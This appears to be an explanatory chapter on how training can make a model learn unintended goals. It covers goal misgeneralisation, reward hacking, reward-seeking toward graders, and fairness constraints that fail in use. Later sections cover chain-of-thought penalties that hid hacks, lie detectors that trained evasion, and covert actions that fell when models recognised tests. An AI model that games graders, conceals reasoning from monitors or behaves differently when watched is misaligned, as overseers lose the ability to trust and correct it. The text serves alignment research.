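Models with equal scores can also differ in what they have learned to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) briefly recounts the best-known example. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. The reward was correct throughout, but in every training level, running to the end had earned the same reward as collecting the coin.

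This is goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define for any kind of learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Under their definition, the model's behaviour in the new situation fits some other goal and not the intended one. The model must also still be capable of the intended goal, in the sense that a little tuning would be enough for it to do well. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the network to contain anything like a desire for the wrong goal.

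Shah and colleagues trained one agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was also present, and the agent learned to follow it. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully and kept losing points, even though its observations included its own past rewards.

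With its view turned upside down instead, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was plain incompetence, and it lowered the score less than following a bad guide did. An agent that does nothing scores about zero, while one that follows a bad guide scores well below zero. The racing boat from the discussion of reward hacking failed differently, going in circles while its score stayed high.

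| Failure | Example | Was the reward right? | Did the skill survive? | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Boat collecting power-ups | No | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Agent following the wrong bot | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Incompetence | Agent with its view upside down | Yes | No | About zero |

The difference in the reward column affects which failures a developer can detect. A developer who can still compute the true reward after release will notice goal misgeneralisation, but reward hacking can go unnoticed because it makes the measured reward look good.

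In a simpler game, an agent on a grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys the next monster that touches the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so an agent that always preferred shields scored about as well as one that preferred them only when they were useful. When they ran the trained agent for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples, though not at every opportunity.

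The training data contained enough information to avoid this, since the agent had earned points for apples and never for a shield. The wrong preference persisted because it lost the agent so few points in training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered many grids without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

This can also happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The ten examples fitted both the rule "ask for whatever is missing" and the rule "always ask something first".

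### What a model learns along with a hack

Differences between models with equal rewards matter even when the reward is flawed. Suppose a model learns to pass coding tests by tampering with them. It might have learned a trick for one kind of test, a habit of doing whatever the instructions allow, or a general readiness to cheat. All three would get the same reward on the coding tasks, but only the last is likely to cause trouble elsewhere.

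Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers trained a model on synthetic documents, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training runs. Models that discovered reward hacks went on to misbehave on unrelated tests, according to the summary in Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

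When the study's training prompts described hacking as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack but picked up much less of the wider misbehaviour. Each hack earned the same reward as before, but the prompt changed which explanation of that reward fitted best, because a model that hacks with permission isn't defying anyone. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe the technique as narrowing the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour, but they call it a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation.

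So the objective did not determine what else the model learned from hacking. Other groups' experiments support this, because broadly similar rewards led to different results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reproduced only some of the wider misbehaviour outside Anthropic, as their title suggests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned context-dependent hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The post contrasts its RL-only method with Anthropic's use of synthetic documents, which may explain the different results.

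The starting model also affects how the trained model behaves. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models transferred a tendency to hack from one problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies why the starting point might matter so much. One of its themes is that behaviours that are already common tend to become more common. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already tries, so a habit that is common at the start is more likely to be reinforced than a rarer one that would have scored equally well.

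### Pleasing the grader

A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will accept. Both strategies lead to the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Such a model may never reward hack if its graders are good enough.

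To distinguish the two strategies, the researchers tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy uses its grader's supposed preferred style more often than the other copy does, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

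Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they expect the tester to like. An early version, whose documents described only one party's preference, did not work. A model that learns only that graders like single quotes may reasonably conclude that users like them too. Giving the grader and another party conflicting preferences removes that explanation for the model's choice.

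Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that version and to gpt-oss-120b's existing lean.

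They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, the leadership or European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

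A repeat of the experiment tested honesty, because quotation marks are trivial. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can complete its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often each version of the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
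|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made the late version honest only when they presented honesty as what the grader wanted. They did not make it dishonest, since its rate before it had seen any documents was already close to the 87%. A developer who saw only the 9% might think the model was trustworthy. A second task, which involved falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

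It is less clear that ties caused the change in o3. Real graders make mistakes, and where their scores conflict with what the developer wants, seeking the grader's approval scores strictly higher than doing what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues recognise that training then pushes directly against the intended behaviour. Better graders would help if those cases drove the change, but not if the two strategies tied and training happened to favour seeking the grader's approval. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

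Flawed rewards can have this effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in which the models could tamper with the unit tests, and both learned to do so. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points for the tampering version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the tampering version and 2 for the original.

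The o3 result also comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a null result is hard to interpret, because they needed many adjustments to get the documents to work. Even so, nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning generally makes models reward-seeking.

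### Why many ties are harmless

The number of tied solutions greatly overstates the problem. In a network with one layer of 100 hidden units, swapping two units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. The units can be arranged in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders, and the network behaves identically in all of them. Some other tied solutions differ only on inputs that nobody will ever supply.

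Optimisers also reach some tied solutions more often than others. In the hospital example, if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, nearly every run ends close to w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, and the spread in the errors falls from 7 units to 0.7. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions gives a broader reason to expect tied models to resemble one another, and the solution people intend is often simple too.

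Models that resemble one another can still all be wrong. With the smaller starting weights, the hospital's models all overestimate by about 5 units. In the coin game, running to the right is probably the simpler solution, because it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong goal in every run. The test that D'Amour and colleagues used would also miss the tie, because it detects ties by differences between seeds, and every seed would produce an agent that runs right.

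More varied data are a better remedy for the coin game. If the coin is off the agent's usual route in 5% of the training levels, an agent that just runs to the end misses 5% of the coins. The two goals then no longer tie, and the intended one scores better on f. The longer episodes did the same for the shields. This works whenever the designer can think of a situation in which the intended goal and its rival lead to different behaviour, and has the resources to include it in the training data.

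Reward-seeking is an exception, as Højmark and colleagues point out. A designer can add any number of environments, but each one has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts the grader will score as well there as a model that does what the designer intends, or better if the grader is flawed. In any environment, seeking reward can lower a model's reward only if the model mispredicts the grader or spends effort predicting it.

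Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a larger family of motivations that would lead a model to score as well as possible in training, and not an especially likely one. According to the paper, it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because inoculation prompting can help well-intentioned models score nearly as well.

### Whether variety favours reward-seeking

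The case for varied data is weaker if, as *Physics of RL* hypothesises, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A model can get high rewards without representing the idea of reward, since in principle it could memorise a good action for every situation. The post uses a toy model to work out when training should nonetheless favour reasoning about reward.

Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt. Its expected reward is s when it does so, and l when it relies on local skill, meaning habits it has learned for that environment. The overall expected reward is

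p·s + (1 − p)·l.

The toy model treats p, s and l as logistic functions of three trainable numbers. Gradient ascent then increases the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(s − l).

When p is tiny it increases slowly, because the model rarely reasons about reward and so training has few chances to reinforce that reasoning. Meanwhile l improves, and once it exceeds s, training pushes p back down. In a single environment, reward-seeking that starts out rare will usually not become common unless it is much easier to learn.

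Suppose there are N environments, and that reasoning about reward carries over fully from each one to all the others while local skills do not carry over at all. The pushes on p add up, so p grows N times as fast relative to l. Suppose also that s is fixed at 0.8, l starts at 0.2, and p and l are equally easy to learn. If p starts at one in 1,000, reward-seeking wins when there are more than about 260 environments. If p starts at one in 10,000, the threshold is about 2,600, so a tendency ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. Simulations in *Physics of RL*, including some in which the environments differ from one another, show a similar trade-off.

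This is consistent with the shields and apples experiment. Variety in training discourages any habit that succeeds only in some environments, such as hoarding shields or running to the right. It leaves whatever succeeds in all of them, which could be the intended goal, a general skill or an interest in the grader.

The result depends on s being larger than l at the start, which readers of the post questioned. Knowing that only the unit tests count doesn't by itself help a model write code that passes them. If reward-seeking relies on the same local skills as everything else, its advantage may be small. Reasoning about the grader also takes effort, which the toy model leaves out, and a penalty on long answers might be enough to outweigh that advantage. Another reader noted that arithmetic also carries over between environments, so varied environments should spread abilities that developers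 want too.

Correcting the toy model could also strengthen the hypothesis. The model treats the skills of the two approaches as separate. If learning to code also made reward-seeking attempts more successful, but not the other way round, s would rise along with l, and reward-seeking would win more easily. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that every attempt is one of two kinds.

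In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, followed with a more general theory. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups for language models. The paper aims to give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments about such changes, most of which have so far been qualitative.

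The o3 results are compatible with the hypothesis that varied training favours reward-seeking, but they hardly test it, because the versions of the model they compare differ in how much of the same kind of training they had, not in how varied it was. The failure to replicate on Olmo 3 is also little evidence against the hypothesis without a comparison of how varied the two training runs were and how often each model reasoned about graders to begin with.

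### An experiment that would decide

*Physics of RL* recommends testing such theories on small language models, because researchers can measure or even set the quantities that matter. The most direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of attempts. The graders should be as close to perfect as possible, for instance by checking answers that have a single correct form, so that pleasing the grader and doing the task earn the same score. After training, researchers would apply Højmark and colleagues' documents to every copy and measure how far each one sides with the grader.

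If varied data and a preference for simplicity are enough, the shift towards the grader should stay flat or shrink as the number of environments grows. If the toy model is right, the shift should increase, and it should do so with fewer environments in models that already reason about graders more often. Researchers could set how often a model does this at the start by fine-tuning it on a few examples of such reasoning. A second set of runs with deliberately flawed graders would show how much of any increase comes from mistakes in the reward. If the shift appeared only in those runs, developers could concentrate on improving their graders.

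The experiment would need many runs. With 300 attempts for each set of documents, as in the test of broken promises, sampling error alone can throw off the measured difference between two models' shifts by about 11 points in either direction. The training seed may have a larger effect, and measuring it would require training each version several times, which is practical for a small model but not for one of o3's size.

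## Whether a requirement met in training holds in use

A model can meet a requirement on its training data and still behave unacceptably in use. The training examples may be unrepresentative by chance. The requirement may limit an average, which can hide a few terrible cases. The people and situations involved in use may also differ from those in the data. More examples from the same source reduce chance errors, but they don't stop an average from hiding terrible cases or show how the world will change.

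### From the sample to the population

Chance strongly affects whether a requirement holds in use, because training pushes a model right up to its limit. In the hiring example, narrowing the gap between the groups always reduces accuracy, so an employer who allows a gap of 0.1 will get a line whose gap on the 1,000 training records is exactly 0.1. As an estimate of the true gap, that figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true gap is over the limit for about half of all training sets and over 0.2 for about 5%.

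Flexible models can make this worse. A network that memorises every training label has an error rate of zero for every group in the training data. It therefore meets any limit on the difference in error rates between groups, however unfair its errors on new people may be.

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) includes an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The rule was that, among people who did reoffend, the share predicted to do so in any of four groups (Black, white, female and male) could be at most 5% higher than the overall share. A small network trained without this rule broke it by only 0.4 percentage points on the training data, but by 4.6 points on new data. Enforcing the rule on the training data reduced the violation on new data only to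 3.8 points, because there was almost no violation on the training data to correct.

One remedy is to enforce the requirement on records that were not used to fit the model's weights. Constrained training can be described as a game in which one player adjusts the weights using the training set, and the other adjusts the Lagrange multipliers using a separate validation set. If the model breaks the requirement on the validation set, the multiplier for that requirement rises, even if the model meets the requirement on the training set. A network may have millions of weights, but there is only about one multiplier per requirement, so the second player has little room to overfit.

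For an idealised version of the algorithm, they prove a bound that does not depend on the size of the model. Suppose there are m requirements, each on a simple rate between 0 and 1, and n validation examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rates differ from the validation rates by less than

√[(m ln(10/r) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n],

where r is the precision to which the algorithm solves the game. With r = 0.01 and δ = 5%, keeping the difference below five percentage points takes about 2,100 validation examples for one requirement and about 12,200 for eight.

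The experiments used a simpler algorithm without this guarantee. Both players used all the training records in the one-dataset version, and each got half in the two-dataset version. The table gives results on test data, averaged over 100 random splits. Violations are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the model more than met every requirement.

| Dataset | Largest violation, one dataset | Largest violation, two datasets | Error rate, one dataset | Error rate, two datasets |
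|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business Entity Resolution | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Splitting the data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets and raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Part of that increase is probably because the weights were fitted to half as many examples. Splitting did not reduce the violation on the fourth dataset, which Google used for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. It had 19 requirements, and the models violated at least one of them even on the records used to enforce them, so overfitting was not the main problem.

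Ramirez and colleagues count this among the few methods that address the gap directly. The held-out safety test is still needed, because the validation set has already influenced the model through the multipliers. The figures are averages, so individual runs may have broken a requirement even where the average is negative.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, ask how many examples a learner needs if it uses the same data to fit the model and enforce the requirements. For each requirement, and for the main objective, their answer is

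N ≥ C · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's loss is then within ε of the best acceptable model's, and the trained model exceeds any limit on an average by at most ε. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the models in Θ are. It is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way, which is 10 for a linear classifier with nine inputs. C is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

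The same formula applies to learning without constraints, so in this sense constraints do not make learning harder. The number of examples needed can still be very large. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 5,200 times C for the linear classifier and 400 million times C for a network with a VC dimension of a million.

The theorem assumes bounded losses and a training algorithm that finds the exact solution to the constrained problem on the sample. It also needs a small correction, because if the best acceptable model lies exactly at a limit on an average, sampling error makes it look unacceptable about half the time, and training may have to return a much worse one. The correction is to relax the limit by ε/2 on the sample and collect enough data to keep sampling error below ε/2.

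Exact solutions cannot be found for most networks, so Chamon and Ribeiro prove a second result for the Lagrangian version of the problem. The result requires losses that are convex in the model's outputs, but they need not be convex in its weights. This excludes raw error rates, which jump when a prediction changes from yes to no. The network must also be able to approximate every function in a larger, convex class, and some network must meet all the requirements by a margin. The approximation error worsens the main objective, and the effect is larger when the requirements are hard to meet.

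The convergence result for the training algorithm also relies on the assumption that ordinary training can nearly minimise the loss for any fixed multipliers. Even then, the result bounds only the combined Lagrangian score, so a final model could meet the bound by breaking a requirement slightly and doing better on the main objective.

More data would still shrink this gap. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, the employer's line would typically miss its limit by about 0.006 instead of 0.06.

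### From the average to the single case

Unlimited data would not help if the requirement itself permits bad cases, as Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost does. Suppose a chatbot's answers have a cost of −1 in 99% of cases and +50 in the other 1%. The average is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49.

The chatbot's average is below the limit of zero, although one answer in a hundred is severe. A t-test on 4,000 held-out answers would typically give a 95% upper confidence bound of about −0.36 on that average. The chatbot would therefore also pass a safety test based on the average, and that result would be correct.

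One alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst cases. The designer first chooses what share of cases, α, counts as the worst. For this chatbot, the average cost is 50 over the worst 1% of answers, 9.2 over the worst 5% and 4.1 over the worst 10%. A limit of zero on any of these would rule the chatbot out. For a cost C, the general formula is

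CVaR = min over t of {t + E[max(0, C − t)] / α}.

With α = 5%, the best t here is −1, which gives −1 + (0.01 × 51)/0.05 = 9.2. The formula contains only an ordinary average and one extra number, t, so a designer can enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier as before.

An estimate based on the worst 1% of answers requires more data than one based on all of them. The worst 1% of 4,000 answers is only 40, so basing the estimate on 4,000 of the worst answers would require 400,000 in total. If severe answers are rarer than that, a sample may miss them altogether, just as a test on 500 patients can miss a harm that affects one in 1,000.

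A cost model's mistakes are also concentrated among its worst scores, so a limit on the worst cases would train the model strongly against answers like the harmless refusal that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe.

Chamon and Ribeiro also allow pointwise constraints, which apply to every case separately. Their algorithm gives each training example its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates the constraint on that example. For new cases, however, the guarantee still allows the model to violate the constraint on a share ε of them. With ε = 1%, the chatbot above would meet the guarantee. By their formula, reducing ε to 0.1% would take about 100 times as many examples.

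The more recent *Everywhere Learning* (2026) also requires pointwise constraints to hold approximately, with high probability. A dose cap built into a model's architecture gives a stronger guarantee because it holds for every input.

In one experiment, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. On the test data, reversing the person's recorded gender changed about 8% of predictions when the network was trained without a constraint, and fewer than 1% when it was trained with a pointwise constraint. They acknowledge that removing gender from the inputs would have been a simpler way to achieve this, but the largest multipliers also identified the people for whom the constraint was hardest to meet, who were more often non-white, born outside the US, or married.

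### Groups hidden inside groups

Averages over groups can hide failures in the same way. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves only Black men and white women, in a population where race and gender are independent and each splits people evenly. The classifier approves half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

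| Share approved | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier approves both races at the same rate and both genders at the same rate, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. An auditor who compared approval rates only by race and by gender separately would find no difference, however many people were in the data.

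The auditor has to check combinations of attributes, and there may be many. Ten yes/no attributes define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, because each attribute can be required to be yes, required to be no, or ignored. For each group, the auditor could estimate the share of the whole population that both belongs to the group and gets rejected. Estimating all 59,049 shares to within five percentage points requires a sample only about four times as large as estimating one.

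A sample that gives that precision for the whole population gives less for a small group within it. If a group makes up 1% of the population, measuring its approval rate to the same precision takes about 385 of its members, which requires a random sample of about 38,500 people.

Computing time is another obstacle when there are too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as finding a rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance, a standard learning problem. No known fast method always solves this problem, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real data.

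In the training method, an Auditor searches for the group with the worst violation, and a Learner retrains with a penalty for that group. The two repeat this thousands of times. The final classifier chooses at random among the classifiers the Learner produced.

The experiment used data from 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor could define groups by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, mostly to do with race. As unfairness fell from 0.025 to zero, the error rate rose from about 12% to about 21%. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. These figures come from the training data, and zero unfairness means that the Auditor's search found no violation.

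An unfairness of 0.025 is also compatible with a large difference in false positive rates, because the measure multiplies that difference by the size of the group. If a group's low-crime communities made up 5% of the data, their false positive rate could differ from the overall rate by 50 percentage points. Some weighting or restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because an imperfect classifier cannot treat every conceivable group equally when the people it misclassifies are themselves a group.

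### From one population to another

Suppose a college uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Among applicants from state schools, it underrates women relative to men by 0.2 of a grade point. Among those from private schools, it overrates women by 0.1. If men and women come from state schools in the same proportion, q, the overall gap is

0.1 − 0.3q.

When a third of applicants come from state schools, the gap is zero. If that share rises to two-thirds, the gap becomes −0.1, although the model still treats each applicant as it did before. Collecting more records from the old intake would not reveal this change, because the gap in that intake was zero.

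*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier et al., 2022) extends the Seldonian approach to changes of this kind. The user names the attribute whose mix will change and supplies either the new proportions or a range for each. If the new proportions are known, the algorithm weights each old record by its group's new share divided by the group's old share. In this example, the weights are 2 for state-school records and 0.5 for private-school ones. The safety test then runs on the weighted records. Because the weights are unequal, the 900 records are only about as informative as 600 equally weighted ones.

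If the user knows only a range for the proportions, the model must pass at the worst proportions in that range. With a limit of 0.05, the college's model is acceptable when the state-school share is between a sixth and a half. A college that knew only that the share was between a third and two-thirds would have to reject the model. In experiments on records of university entrance exams and later grades, the models this method returned stayed fair after such shifts, while existing methods often returned unfair ones.

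The guarantee holds only if nothing changes within each group, so it would fail if the exam changed or if state schools began coaching their pupils for it. People can also change their behavior in response to the model, as when borrowers learn what a lender looks for. Reweighting old records cannot represent applicants from abroad if the records contain none.

A designer who cannot predict what will change after training can try to limit the share of cases that change. If at most a share η of cases change, and costs span a range of width b, the average cost can rise by at most ηb. For the chatbot with costs of −1 and +50, b is 51, so a change in 1% of cases could raise the average cost by 0.51, from −0.49 to 0.02, which is over the limit. This would happen if the share of prompts that provoke severe answers rose from 1% to 2%.

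### New languages, long conversations and agents

Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee of high-confidence RLHF can weaken as people's language changes, as harmful prompts become more common, or as users reword requests to evade detection. They leave these cases to future work. Even a limit on length can fail to carry over from training, and Liu and colleagues' token budget did not hold on benchmark problems.

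How much a developer can do depends on the kind of change. If the share of prompts in Spanish is likely to rise from 5% to 30%, the developer can account for this by weighting the held-out examples, as long as the set contains enough Spanish and Spanish speakers keep asking similar things. Weighting cannot help with a language that is missing from the set.

A requirement is harder to maintain in long conversations, because the model's earlier answers become part of each new prompt, so a safety test on single questions doesn't cover prompts like the one that produces the tenth reply. When a model acts as an agent, the behaviour measure g may also need replacing, since a cost model trained on written answers has not been trained to score the harm from a deleted file or a mistaken payment. A new setting can also reveal an unintended goal, as when the agent ran to the end of the level even though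 the coin was elsewhere.

Chamon and Ribeiro's theory allows each requirement to have its own data distribution. A developer could therefore set separate limits on harm for Spanish prompts, long conversations and agent tasks, though each limit would need its own sample. Good results on short English questions could then no longer offset bad results in those settings. More data help in this case, but only if they come from the setting that the limit covers.

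Attackers look for the inputs on which a model fails, so its average performance on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how well it will withstand attacks.

Developers can also keep testing after release. Suppose they measured a 1% rate of severe answers before release. If people then judged about 1,200 randomly chosen answers from after release, developers would have a 90% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it had not changed. Some users would already have received the extra severe answers by then.

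## Whether penalising a behaviour removes it or hides it

A training penalty lowers the score only of behaviour that the grader detects. A model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving less or by showing fewer signs of misbehaviour, and its score improves equally either way. Continued testing after release has the same limit, because it finds only the failures that reviewers can recognise.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its attempts and mentions it in 80% of those cases, so a grader that relies on the mentions flags 8% of attempts. Training could lower the flagged rate to 2% either by cutting shortcuts to 2.5% of attempts, with 80% still mentioned, or by leaving shortcuts at 10% of attempts, with only 20% mentioned.

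If shortcuts help the model score well, hiding them is the better strategy. Let b be the share of attempts with a shortcut, d the share of shortcuts the grader detects, v the reward a shortcut gains, and λ the penalty for a detected one. Shortcuts then change the average reward by

b(v − λd).

Lowering d always raises this number, but lowering b raises it only while λd is greater than v. With v = 1, λ = 5 and d = 80%, a shortcut gains 1 point and loses 4 on average, so training discourages it. But if d drops below 20% before the shortcuts have disappeared, they gain more than they lose on average, and training encourages them.

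### When a penalty reached the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the chain of thought. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

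| What Google measured | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to reward hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure is a 61% fall in vocabulary, and openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen by much less. If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. The vocabulary may have shrunk more because the model used fewer of these words per hack, or because it stopped discussing shortcuts it didn't take.

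In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the terms stayed about as common throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It's less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning can make hacking more common whenever hacks earn reward. Settling that would require comparing the hacking rates in the two runs.

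The run was small, and no production model came from it. Google's count of silent hacks also depends on signs in the solutions, so it would miss any hack that left no sign there. The figures do not show that the model intended to conceal anything. Training reduces wording that tends to come before a low score, and that alone could make the hacks silent.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a similar accident at OpenAI, with less visible effects. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found that the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant.

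The two results are compatible if the pressure on the reasoning was much weaker at OpenAI. But an average can stay constant while a rare behaviour disappears. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward only in those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts in a million across the whole run (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing OpenAI's measure, and developers would lose the evidence they most needed. The reviewer thinks this kind of suppression is unlikely (perhaps 3%) and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had raised.

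### How good a detector has to be

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training against a lie detector works. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the information the model was given. They used 5% of the examples to train a detector on a model's internal activity, then used the detector to help label the rest for training. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

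If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model tells lies of every kind, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than the 1 point for a truthful answer whenever t is above one-third. Yet models trained with GRPO, which learns from a model's own attempts, lied in the vast majority of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the dataset. Lying still scored higher because the models had learned to tell mostly lies that the detector missed. A catch rate measured before training can therefore greatly overstate how many of the trained model's lies the detector will catch.

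Models trained with better detectors lied less. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 93% when the detector caught 57%. At a catch rate of about 70%, lying also fell towards zero as the coefficient β rose, which strengthened the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired answers, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. Because DPO doesn't score the model's own attempts, the model has less opportunity to learn which lies go undetected.

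The same penalty can remove lying or hide it, depending on the detector and the training method. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other models, because Cundy and Gleave used one synthetic dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, all of which had already had some training in honesty. They recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, but developers can measure that rate only on lies they already know about.

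### Evidence that training reduces bad behaviour

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a large reduction in covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They trained models to read and reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. On a range of tests unlike the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards.

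However, o3 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less common. OpenAI has since acknowledged that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Suppose o3 never took a covert action in a test it recognised, and its behaviour in the other tests had not changed. Recognition could then explain the whole fall in covert actions only if o3 recognised at least 97% of the tests after training. That seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out by reading o3's reasoning, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Less recognition could still explain part of the fall.

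Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide broader evidence from smaller models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents to invent training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The target models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

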